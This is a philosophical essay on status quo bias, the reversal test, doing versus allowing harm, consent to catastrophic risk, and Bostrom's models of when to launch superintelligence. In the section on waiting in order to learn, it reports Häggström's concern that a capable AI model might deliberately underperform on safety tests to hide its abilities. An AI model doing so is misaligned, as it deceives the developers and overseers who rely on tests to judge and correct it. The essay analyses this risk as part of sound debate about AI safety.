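In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the description of the test needs to be changed and the burden of proof clarified. The original wording gives some support to both complaints. At different points, Bostrom and Ord ask for "some good reason", a "sufficient reason", a "strong justification" and a "convincing argument". An opponent might easily have some good reason without having a convincing argument.

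The official wording is also too strict, because it requires the objector to explain why no change to the parameter would be an improvement. Someone who appeals to transition costs doesn't have to believe that. A person can even be certain that the present value isn't the best one and still be right to keep it. Suppose a patient takes 50 milligrams of a drug. Her doctor knows that the ideal dose is either 40 or 60, thinks the two equally likely and can't find out which. Assume that the harm from a wrong dose is the square of the error in milligrams. At 50 milligrams the harm is certain to be 100. At 60 it is either 0 or 400, an average of 200, and the same is true at 40. Even at 51 the average is 101. The doctor should therefore oppose both raising and lowering the dose, although she knows that one of those changes would help.

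This is a version of the argument from risk, so Bostrom and Ord could accept it as an adequate answer. They could add that our ignorance about intelligence is not so evenly balanced, because hardly anyone thinks we would be better off with less of it.

Clarke also argues that they overlook one way of meeting the burden. A natural candidate is the objection that attempts to improve people tend to backfire. Someone who believes that any large attempt to alter human beings is likely to go wrong has a reason to oppose both raising and lowering intelligence, even if the present level isn't the best. Browne and Clarke (2019) examine this objection in *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring*. They also examine the doubt, which they trace to Clarke's earlier article, that we lack evidence that greater intelligence would make us happier.

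Browne and Clarke conclude that the objection that enhancement may backfire is much weaker than its users suppose. Familiar methods of self-improvement backfire too, as religious wars and persecutions show. Conservatives point to the failure of the communist planned economies, but they tend to pass over successes such as the Marshall Plan and the abolition of slavery. Controlled trials could also reveal many bad effects while only a few people were taking part. Browne and Clarke admit that a trial may not reveal harms that appear only when a whole society adopts an enhancement. This exception is important because many of the harms that opponents of cognitive enhancement fear, such as greater inequality, are of this kind.

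Finally, Clarke thinks the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe. They limit it to continuous parameters, which many proposals don't involve. For example, a country thinking of abolishing its monarchy can't consider the same change in the opposite direction. Even when a proposal involves a continuous parameter, the test may change few minds. Bostrom and Ord say that it sometimes seems less powerful in economic policy than in debates about altering human beings. They suggest that people may be less biased about economic policy because they have more experience thinking about changes to it.

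### Whether a person is a set of separate parameters

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to the view of human beings underlying the reversal test. He thinks Bostrom and Ord treat a person as a collection of parameters, each of which is either at its best level or not, and which engineers could improve in isolation. In his view, this ignores that people live in a particular historical situation and can judge new technologies only from within it.

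The test allows for traits affecting one another. It concerns the overall consequences of changing intelligence, so if cleverer people would also be lonelier, their loneliness counts against the change. Interaction between traits also doesn't by itself mean that a change in either direction would make things worse. The best level of intelligence may depend on how patient and well educated people are, but the present level can still be too low for people with the patience and education they actually have. Nordmann's objection is stronger where the parts have adapted to one another, as hearts have to bodies and doorways have to people's heights. Changing one part alone in either direction would then probably make things worse, but someone still has to show that intelligence is like this.

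Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, doubts that traits like intelligence lie on a continuous scale. He had a stake in the matter, because Bostrom and Ord had criticised his earlier claim that nobody would gain an advantage if all parents selected for intelligence. He also argues that raising and lowering intelligence might be bad for different reasons, since raising it might threaten equality and lowering it might threaten justice. This is a legitimate kind of answer, but it is incomplete, because he would have to show that the loss of equality outweighs everything people would gain from even a small increase in intelligence.

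He also objects that the present isn't a fixed point, because people and societies keep changing. Average height, for example, has risen as nutrition has improved, and Bostrom and Ord find it extremely implausible that the inconvenience of people being taller could justify the medical risks and costs of stopping the trend. So the drawbacks that justify not making everyone four inches taller don't justify keeping average height where it is. When a parameter is already changing, defenders of the status quo have to say whether they mean its current value or the course it would take by default.

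### What a failed test proves

Nordmann also objects to where Bostrom and Ord place the burden of proof. People who want action against global warming have to produce evidence that it is a threat. He argues that Bostrom and Ord reverse this burden when they expect people who refuse to prepare for an unknowable future to show that they aren't biased. He compares this to creationists wanting equal treatment for their doctrine unless biologists can offer absolute proof of evolution. *Limits to human enhancement* similarly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a change would make life better.

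These objections aren't decisive, because failing the test doesn't commit anyone to supporting enhancement. The burden falls only on someone who has claimed that raising the parameter and lowering it would both be bad. Someone who thinks the question is premature, or who says she doesn't know, has claimed neither. Whoever proposes the enhancement still has to show that it would help. Nordmann accuses his opponents of offering a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing cognitive enhancement. But the height example shows that they leave room for other positions, and he admits that his charge doesn't straightforwardly apply to the double test.

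Bostrom and Ord sometimes claim too much. They write that if opponents of cognitive enhancement can't pass the test, "the indictment of status quo bias stands". But a person may have a good reason that she can't put into words, or may have forgotten the reasons that once persuaded her. They also infer that if someone's considered judgement changes after the test, bias had affected her earlier one, but she may have learned something from the comparison. Opponents may also have a kind of reason that Bostrom and Ord don't discuss. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist, though Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, find no sweeping objection to enhancement in his view.

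Someone who fails the test should give a reason for her view, and until she does, we should trust her judgement less. Her failure doesn't show that the change she opposes would be good. If a councillor opposes both a higher and a lower speed limit and can't say why, we have learned that her opinion is poorly supported. To find out whether the limit is too high, too low or about right, we need data on accidents and journey times.

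## The case for favouring restraint and the existing state

Many people who favour restraint have reasons for it, unlike the councillor who had none for keeping the speed limit where it is. Some reasons are moral and concern what we may do to other people or what we owe to things that already exist. Others are based on how little we know about anything new.

### Leaving a man to die and driving over him

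In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot describes two rescues in which we are driving to save five people from drowning in a rising tide. In the first, we hear that someone else is in danger elsewhere, but we can't help him and still reach the five in time. Foot thinks we may leave him to die. In the second, a man lies trapped on a narrow road, and we can reach the five only by driving over him. If we stop, he will be all right, but the five will drown. Foot thinks we must stop. In both cases either one person dies or five do, so the number of deaths can't explain why we may drive on in the first but not in the second.

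Foot argues that in the first story we allow a danger that already threatened the man to kill him, while in the second we would start the series of events that kills him. That would violate his right to non-interference, and interfering with someone usually takes more to justify than withholding help. This applies even when the death isn't part of our plan. Foot says it would be wrong to make a substance that would save many people if we knew that fumes from the process would poison one person.

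Omissions can still be wrong. Foot (1967) points out in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. A man who lets his child starve may be guilty of murder.

Foot also makes an exception for diverting a danger that already exists. We may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people, but we may turn a flood towards a place where fewer people will drown. If seeding a hurricane would send it away from a city and towards a village, it looks more like diverting a flood than starting one, so someone can accept Foot's distinction and still favour seeding.

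Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm by arguing that a right against interference is stronger than a right to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out his reasoning. If others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over his own body, which would in effect belong to the community.

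The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder replies that Quinn has shown only that some rights must take priority, and that these could be our rights over the upper half of our bodies. Fiona Woollard tries to fill this gap by arguing that my body is really mine only if other people may not intrude on it and may not always demand that I use it for their benefit. The first condition forbids them to harm me, and the second sometimes permits me to let them come to harm.

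### Bennett's and Kagan's objections

According to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, I do a harm if most of the ways I could have behaved would have avoided it, and I allow it if most of them would have led to it. If I pour salt on a slug, almost anything else I might have done would have spared it. If I fail to move a slug out of a car's path, almost anything else I might have done would also have left it to die. On this account, doing and allowing differ only in how many of the alternatives would have avoided the harm, which hardly seems to matter morally. Bennett thinks killing seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid killing someone than to save someone. When the two are equally easy, he sees no moral difference.

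Bennett's account gives odd results in some cases. Quinn imagines that Henry is sitting near a tiny electrical circuit. If he keeps perfectly still, dust will settle on it and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so on Bennett's account Henry does the harm by sitting still, but most of us would say he allows it. Bennett answers with a man who finds himself sitting on someone's chest and suffocates her by not moving. That is a fair example of killing by keeping still, but it doesn't show that the number of alternatives makes it killing.

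Howard-Snyder's counterexample is harder to answer. An assassin shoots a man while a second assassin waits across the street, ready to fire if the first one hesitates. Most of the things the first assassin could have done would have ended in the man's death, so by Bennett's criterion he only allowed it, even though he fired the shot.

Shelly Kagan attacks another way of distinguishing doing harm from allowing it, which is to ask whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. He imagines a king who refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance. The brother starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test implies that the king killed him, although the king only let him die. We could ask instead whether the harm would have happened if the agent had reacted differently, but that would erase the distinction,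 because a bystander who watches someone drown could have reacted differently too. Bennett and Kagan both doubt that any account can fit our judgements about cases and also pick out something morally important.

Kagan has also weakened a well-known argument on his own side. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who intends to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. The two men seem equally wicked, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan objects that one matched pair cannot settle the question, because a factor might matter in some circumstances and not in others. Foot replies more simply that adults have a special duty to look after children, so the second man also violates a strict duty.

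The judgement that we may not drive over the man on the road is more secure than any of these theories, so the lack of an agreed definition doesn't refute it. But without a definition, unfamiliar cases are hard to judge, and regulators often face them.

Refusing to license the heart drug may be worse than merely allowing people to die. The disease kills them and the regulator didn't cause it, but a company wants to sell the drug, patients want to take it, and only the law prevents them. In a case from Jeff McMahan, a man jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net under him, and an enemy of the man pulls the net away. The enemy didn't start the fall, but most people would say that he killed the man. Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is worse than merely allowing harm when the thing that would have saved them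 doesn't belong to the agent, and the drug doesn't belong to the regulator. She might reply that she is refusing to let anyone put up an untested net, which is different from removing one. Still, she is not in the position of the driver who passes a stranger because he has other people to save. A government that declines to pay for the drug is closer to that position.

The distinction between harming and allowing harm may also demand far too much restraint. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that almost anything we do will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future. If harming is harder to justify than allowing harm, perhaps we should do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that we should look at whether our behaviour raises anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. Driving to the shops, for example, doesn't raise the risk to any particular person born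 in 2300, as far as we can tell.

Unruh's reply makes the distinction easier to apply and narrows the case for precaution. If no one can predict whom the heart drug will harm, it lowers the risk to every patient, so the distinction gives the regulator little reason to refuse it. It gives her a much better reason to refuse a technology that endangers people who will get nothing from it, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant.

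### Whether people must agree to a catastrophic risk

Häggström argues that whoever imposes a catastrophic risk on people needs their agreement. He asks us to imagine sitting in a taxi with our two closest relatives. A bridge ahead is starting to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. We would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the AI model GPT-5.

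Häggström finds three differences between the driver and Altman, and thinks that each gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint. First, we know how dangerous the jump is, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new AI model will kill everyone. Second, the driver endangers four people and Altman eight billion, although a new model could also do far more good than saving five minutes. Third, the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked few people, if any.

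The taxi case doesn't show that consent matters, because the driver shouldn't jump even if consent counts for nothing. If each passenger has forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens each of their lives by about five months on average, in return for five minutes.

Suppose instead that one of our relatives is having a heart attack, the hospital is across the bridge, and waiting would give her a 10% chance of dying. Waiting would then cause 0.1 deaths on average, and jumping 0.04. Jumping might well be right, but it still seems wrong for the driver to do it without asking us, which supports Häggström's view that consent matters in its own right. The case for jumping also depends heavily on the benefits, and an AI model that would save millions of lives is more like the drive to hospital than the drive that saves five minutes.

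Häggström knows of one earlier decision to risk everything. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them examined the question and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Those in charge still went ahead with the test, without knowing, as we do now, that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire.

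A patient can refuse an operation, but Häggström concedes that if everyone could veto any project that affected them, large projects would be impossible and technological progress would stop. Without a veto, some people will face risks they never accepted. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. In August 2025 he thought nothing of the kind existed. He adds that even if AI turned out not to be catastrophic, it would probably transform work and the rest of society, which is another reason to ask people first.

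A vote gives people much less protection than a veto. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of human extinction that someone would accept in exchange for continued AI development their "Faust parameter", and he puts his own at 2%. Häggström says only that his is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He accepts that some risks are too small to object to, since even crossing a street could conceivably set off a chain of events that ends in a world war, but this leaves a lot of room for disagreement about risks between that level and 2%. If 60% of voters agree with Aaronson, the other 40% will have to live with a risk they would have refused, even though the vote may make the decision legitimate.

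People dying of diseases that AI might help to cure haven't agreed to wait either. Häggström can treat them differently only if exposing people to a new danger is worse than leaving them in an old one, so his argument depends on something like Foot's distinction. Someone who rejects that distinction can demand consent for a delay too, and then no course of action has everyone's consent.

AI developers sometimes say that if they held back, somebody else would build the same thing. Howard-Snyder's first assassin could have made the same argument. Häggström thinks it partly explains the developers' behaviour but doesn't excuse it.

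### Keeping what is already valuable

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He thinks we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it has, and that we can also value it for its special relation to us. He suggests more briefly that we have to accept some things as given.

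In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel illustrates the idea with the story of Job. God allows Satan to kill Job's children and destroy his wealth, and later gives Job ten more children and twice as many animals as before. If children mattered only as containers of value, Job would have nothing to regret. Nebel thinks we have a similar reason to save the *Mona Lisa* or the University of Oxford, even if something slightly better of the same kind would replace it.

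Nebel uses "status quo bias" for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not the preference is a mistake. In this sense, the bias can be rational if it responds to a reason to preserve something valuable, but the mere fact that something exists is not such a reason. He imagines a genie who offers to make Britain drive on the right without the usual expense or confusion. The genie would reverse the road signs and give drivers vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because it is the current arrangement. If the genie instead offered to replace Oxford with a slightly better university, Parliament would have a reason to refuse, because something valuable would be lost.

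Nebel also argues against economists who call status quo bias irrational while holding that reason can't tell us what to want. In one experiment, people choosing a new car tended to prefer whichever colour the experimenters had arbitrarily made the status quo. More information wouldn't necessarily change their minds, since they may already know everything relevant about the colours. An economist who calls the preference arbitrary seems to mean that nothing about the colours counts in favour of it, which would mean admitting that there are reasons for preferences beyond what people happen to want.

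Cohen's principle lets someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence answer the reversal test by saying that either change would damage something valuable, such as our existing ways of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence might outweigh the loss. Bostrom and Ord's story of the poisoned water suggests that the benefits often would, since hardly anyone would restore the poison to protect a way of life.

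The principle is hard to use in policy unless we know how much weight to give it. The bias Cohen defends is not absolute, according to *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book that contains his essay. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen telling readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour it when it conflicts with other truths. On Cohen's view, an official deciding whether to replace an old market hall with a hospital has a reason to keep the hall, but she cannot learn from him whether the reason to build the hospital is stronger.

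Other critics doubt that we need the principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that someone who cares only about producing the most value can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable in itself. A new cathedral might be more beautiful than the old one but would have no history, so it might not be more valuable overall. For the official with the market hall, this explanation and Cohen's lead to much the same conclusion.

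The essay *Against Conservatism About Value* makes a more damaging objection. We know that people irrationally cling to the status quo, and Cohen's principle offers a theoretical justification for doing so, so we should distrust the intuitions that support the principle. I think this bias does give us good reason to distrust our feelings about institutions and customs, but it doesn't explain Job's grief well.

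Nebel also offers a more speculative defence, based on Larry Temkin's doubts about ranking outcomes. Temkin thinks A might be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. There may then be no best option, and we need some fixed point to compare the options with. Nebel suggests the existing state, but using it as a fixed point doesn't give us a reason to stay there. If all three options are better than what we have now, we should still choose one of them.

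Even in its strongest form, Cohen's principle protects valuable things, not inaction. The council that wants to keep its village dry has to act, by raising the river bank. The principle supports opposing a dam that would drown an old valley, but it gives little support for keeping a new medicine off the market, since the medicine destroys nothing and the patients are valuable and already exist. The principle also does not protect injustice. Where good and bad come together, as with the pyramids and slavery in ancient Egypt, Nebel believes that ending the injustice usually matters more than preserving the good.

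### What a long record of survival shows

Taleb and colleagues give a reason for favouring old things that doesn't depend on those things being valuable. Sunstein had accused advocates of precaution of believing that nature is benign. Taleb and colleagues reply that their argument relies only on nature's track record. The earth has been through trillions of small variations over three billion years without losing all life, whereas a new technology has no comparable history.

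A long record without a catastrophe is stronger evidence of safety than a short one. Suppose people have followed some practice for 3,000 years without a catastrophe. If the risk had been 0.1% a year, the chance of this would be only about 5%, so the true risk is probably lower. Over three years, even a practice with a 63% annual risk would have about the same chance of avoiding catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues compare people who infer safety from a few successful trials to someone who thinks Russian roulette is safe because nobody died last time.

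Taleb and colleagues use this argument against genetically modified crops. Farmers who breed plants traditionally make small, local changes, and a harmful variety tends to die out before it spreads. Putting a fish gene into a tomato skips that long process of selection, and the new plant may soon be growing all over the world. They also think doubts about scientific models should make us more cautious. If we don't trust a climate model, the true outcome could be much better or much worse than it predicts, and only the worse outcomes can ruin us.

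But we have evidence besides a track record. We know something about potatoes, so nobody thinks a new variety has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. Taleb and colleagues answer that biologists don't know enough about how a modified plant will affect whole ecosystems. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far knowledge of a mechanism can make up for a short track record.

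Our own survival is also problematic evidence that natural variations pose little danger, because anyone who looks back will find that life survived, whether the danger was small or life was lucky. This affects Taleb and colleagues' argument that if natural variations had been more dangerous, we wouldn't be here. The fossil record is less vulnerable to this problem because it includes disasters that life came through. It shows major extinctions millions of years apart, which suggests that the natural risk in any one century is low.

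The argument becomes much weaker when the environment changes, because a record of safety applies only to the conditions it was observed under. Some of the best examples come from Taleb and colleagues themselves. Pathogens tend to evolve to be less deadly to their usual hosts but can be very dangerous when they move to a new one, as HIV was when it passed from apes to humans. Economic data from the 1980s onwards looked so stable that economists called the period the "great moderation", but financial firms were becoming more dependent on one another, and in 2008 failures spread through the whole system.

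Suppose that global air travel changed the conditions of our 3,000-year-old practice fifty years ago. Keeping live animals at a market may be an example, since an infection that once stayed in a village can now cross an ocean in a day. Only the last fifty years are then direct evidence of the present risk, and fifty years without incident are compatible with a risk of almost 6% a year.

So the survival argument favours what is old, which may be very different from what exists now. Today's world of global supply chains and mass air travel is itself new. Taleb and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend barriers that stop shocks from spreading, and they would rather remove a source of danger than add a new device to control it. Both measures change the existing state.

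In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen suggests that our attachment to the status quo probably has some lasting adaptive value, and criticises Bostrom and Ord for trying to remove its influence. An instinct that helped our ancestors may well be worth considering. But it developed among people who could do little to alter the world beyond their immediate surroundings, so its age is weak evidence about how we should regulate a gene therapy.

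### Waiting in order to learn

The last reason for restraint doesn't depend on any special respect for the past. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. We can leave the land alone this year and still build on it next year, but once we build, we can't get the wilderness back. When we expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, keeping both possibilities open has a value of its own, which economists call *option value*.

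Suppose we can launch a technology that nobody will be able to withdraw. It has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case we gain 100, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case we lose 500. We could also wait, which would lose us 5.

| | If it is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, find out, and launch only if it is safe | 95 | −5 | 85 |
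| Wait, learn nothing, and launch anyway | 95 | −505 | 35 |

Launching now is better than never launching, but waiting to find out is worth more than twice as much as launching now. This follows from ordinary averages, without relying on status quo bias or giving losses extra weight. If we learn nothing by waiting, however, we lose 5 by delaying and gain nothing in return.

Most tests fall between these extremes. Suppose that waiting gives us time for a test that never condemns a safe technology but catches a dangerous one only some of the time. Each 10% of dangerous technologies it catches brings a benefit of 5, which equals the loss from the delay. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the test would catch more than one in ten. Even a poor test can justify waiting when a mistake would do great harm and a delay would do little.

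The advantage of waiting also depends on the launch being irreversible. If we could discover that a technology was dangerous by using it, and withdraw it after losing only 20, launching at once would be worth 88 on average, slightly more than waiting for a perfect test.

What we learn by waiting must also be able to change our decision. The heart drug would save far more patients than its suspected side effect could kill, so the regulator should approve it whatever the trials show about that side effect. Patients would die while the regulator waited for results that wouldn't change its decision. More trials make sense only if they might reveal something much worse, or show which patients shouldn't take the drug. The deaths during the delay are also irreversible, and such deaths are central to Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence.

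Häggström's criticisms of AI safety tests raise the same difficulty. He argued in 2025 that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter in use, and that a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do. If he is right, developers would learn little from a delay spent repeating those tests, though a delay spent inventing better ones could be very useful.

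Sometimes the only way to learn about a danger is to face it. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, models someone walking back to camp who sees the grass move and doesn't know how often there is a snake in it. He can cross the grass or make a long detour, and he finds out whether there was a snake only if he crosses. De Lara shows that the best strategy is to cross for as long as the evidence makes it worthwhile. If bad experiences mean it no longer is, he should take the detour for ever, since he will get no new evidence that could change his mind.

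The walker's caution is rational given what he knows, but it may still be mistaken. If he is bitten early on, he may spend the rest of his life avoiding grass that is nearly always empty. He would do better to poke the grass with a stick or watch other people cross it. Regulators can similarly run small trials or study countries that have already approved a product. A regulator who bans a product and does neither may know no more about its dangers ten years later.

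## The case for comparing complete courses of action

Anyone who proposes to wait has to say what will happen during the wait. Bostrom applies this requirement to every option, including never acting, because he thinks each has its own dangers. He asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, if all that matters is how long and how well people now alive will live.

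### Why surgery and not Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks developing superintelligence differs from playing Russian roulette, to which critics have compared AI development. Refusing to play Russian roulette keeps a person safe, and surviving it leaves them no better off than before. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on the dangers of AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases, reverse ageing and help to prevent wars and engineered pandemics.

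Bostrom therefore prefers to compare humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and a disease that will otherwise kill him. The patient's choice depends on how risky the operation is, how fast the disease is progressing, whether a better surgeon may soon be available, how much he would enjoy life afterwards, and how he feels about risk. Bostrom's models represent each of these factors with a number.

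The analogy is flawed in one important way, because a patient's children live on if the operation fails, but no children would be left if the launch of a superintelligence killed everyone. A closer comparison would be an operation on all of humanity at once, to which few of the patients have agreed.

### How much risk a longer life could justify

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

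Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better for life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on the hope of rejuvenation. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%, which is still the risk of playing Russian roulette with two bullets in a six-shooter.

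Bostrom's general formula also allows life after the launch to be better as well as longer. Launching at once raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀·*m*₁)/(*q*₁·*m*₀)

*m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch. *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. The formula works because someone with a constant death rate *m* lives 1/*m* years on average, so a death rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 years. Never launching is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching is worth (1 − *x*)·*q*₁/*m*₁. If life became twice as good, the limit would rise from 97% to 98.6% in the first example and from 33% to 67% in the second.

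At a risk of 97%, people's expected lifespan is 3% of 1,400 years, or 42 years, which is slightly more than 40. Like the gambler's average wealth, this is an average rather than a forecast, because everyone almost certainly dies at once and there is a small chance that they live for many centuries.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

Developers could also launch superintelligence later, when they have made it safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk of catastrophe at launch falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at 2.5% a year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

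(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If safety improves by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes a little over nine years to get there. Bostrom gives these waiting times, among others:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
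| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when the risk is high and safety improves slowly but not negligibly. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly. If it hardly improves, people gain little by waiting, so in most cases they should launch immediately. The advice is also consistent over time. Someone who should wait three years today should wait only two when she asks again next year, because the risk will have fallen by then.

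However, the death rate in this model is too high for short delays. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years, because most people die when they are old. If we use 0.76% instead, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about eleven years rather than eight months. The true answer is somewhat lower, because people now alive will become more likely to die as they age, but it is still years rather than months. So even on a person-affecting view, the case for haste is weaker than the table suggests.

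### Impatience, better lives and fear of risk

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, which reduces the value of each year by a fixed percentage for every year until it arrives. At a rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk that would justify launching now rather than never drops from 97% to about 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, it is best to wait 29 years before launching, whereas without discounting it is best to launch at once.

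The prospect of a better life after the launch shortens the best wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with 3% discounting, the best wait in Bostrom's model is 11.3 years if life after the launch is no better than today, 6.7 years if it is twice as good, and 4.1 years if it is ten times as good. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, launching at once would be wrong in this model when the risk was above about 34%, because waiting would improve people's chances of ever enjoying that life.

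Impatience can also favour haste when people expect much better lives. In the same example, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life will be no better, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life will be twice as good. An impatient person worries more about dying soon, but is also more reluctant to put off the better years.

Bostrom then accounts for risk aversion. He observes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. He therefore uses a standard formula in which each additional year of life adds less value than the one before, and he takes the degree of risk aversion from research in health economics. In the example with life twice as good and 3% discounting, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

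This is a mild form of caution. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling her remaining years. If she did not discount future years, she would accept up to about a 93% chance of immediate death for the chance of living 1,400 years instead of 40. Many people who dislike the coin toss would presumably refuse these bets too.

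Even among people who care only about their own lives, the best launch date varies. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose if a launch fails and may not live to see a later launch, so she should usually want it sooner than someone young and comfortable. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. He also considers a view that points the other way, on which a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from further years. The old would then gain little from a successful launch, while the young would still have much to lose from a failed one.

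Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people dislike the illness and loneliness of old age, not the extra years. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study suggests that old people value staying alive. But it also casts some doubt on the assumption that superintelligence would make life twice as good, since these patients valued a year in excellent health at no more than about 1.1 years in their current health. Bostrom could reply that he expects superintelligence to improve much more than health.

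### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study that system and use it in their research, and to slow down as the easy improvements run out. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The first two stages together cut the risk by nearly half.

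In most of these examples, developers should pause for a few months to a few years before launching. If they can also choose how fast to build the system, they should often build it faster than they otherwise would, to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

We can calculate how much speeding up development would increase the risk in one of Bostrom's examples. The system is five years away, a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that risk falls by 5% a year until the system arrives. The best pause after its arrival is 1.3 years, by the end of which the risk is about 20%. If developers could have the system immediately, they should still pause for 1.3 years, but the risk at launch would be about 26%. They would launch five years earlier, with a risk about six percentage points higher.

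We shouldn't put much weight on the exact lengths of these pauses, because many of them last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows down. The models support pausing for as long as the risk is falling quickly, but they don't show how long that will be.

Developers may also learn during the pause how dangerous the system is. Bostrom adds to his model imperfect tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail, and calculates when to launch given the results so far. In one example, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises slightly, because good results make it reasonable to launch early. Either way, people do better than by fixing a date in advance, provided those in charge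 are willing to act on bad results.

The best launch date also depends on the background risk. If AI systems just short of superintelligence made wars or biological attacks more likely, waiting would become more dangerous. If medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, people could wait much longer. Bostrom suggests that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone the launch for 50 years, because most of us could still expect to be alive. Such a breakthrough would considerably weaken the comparison with a fatal disease, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

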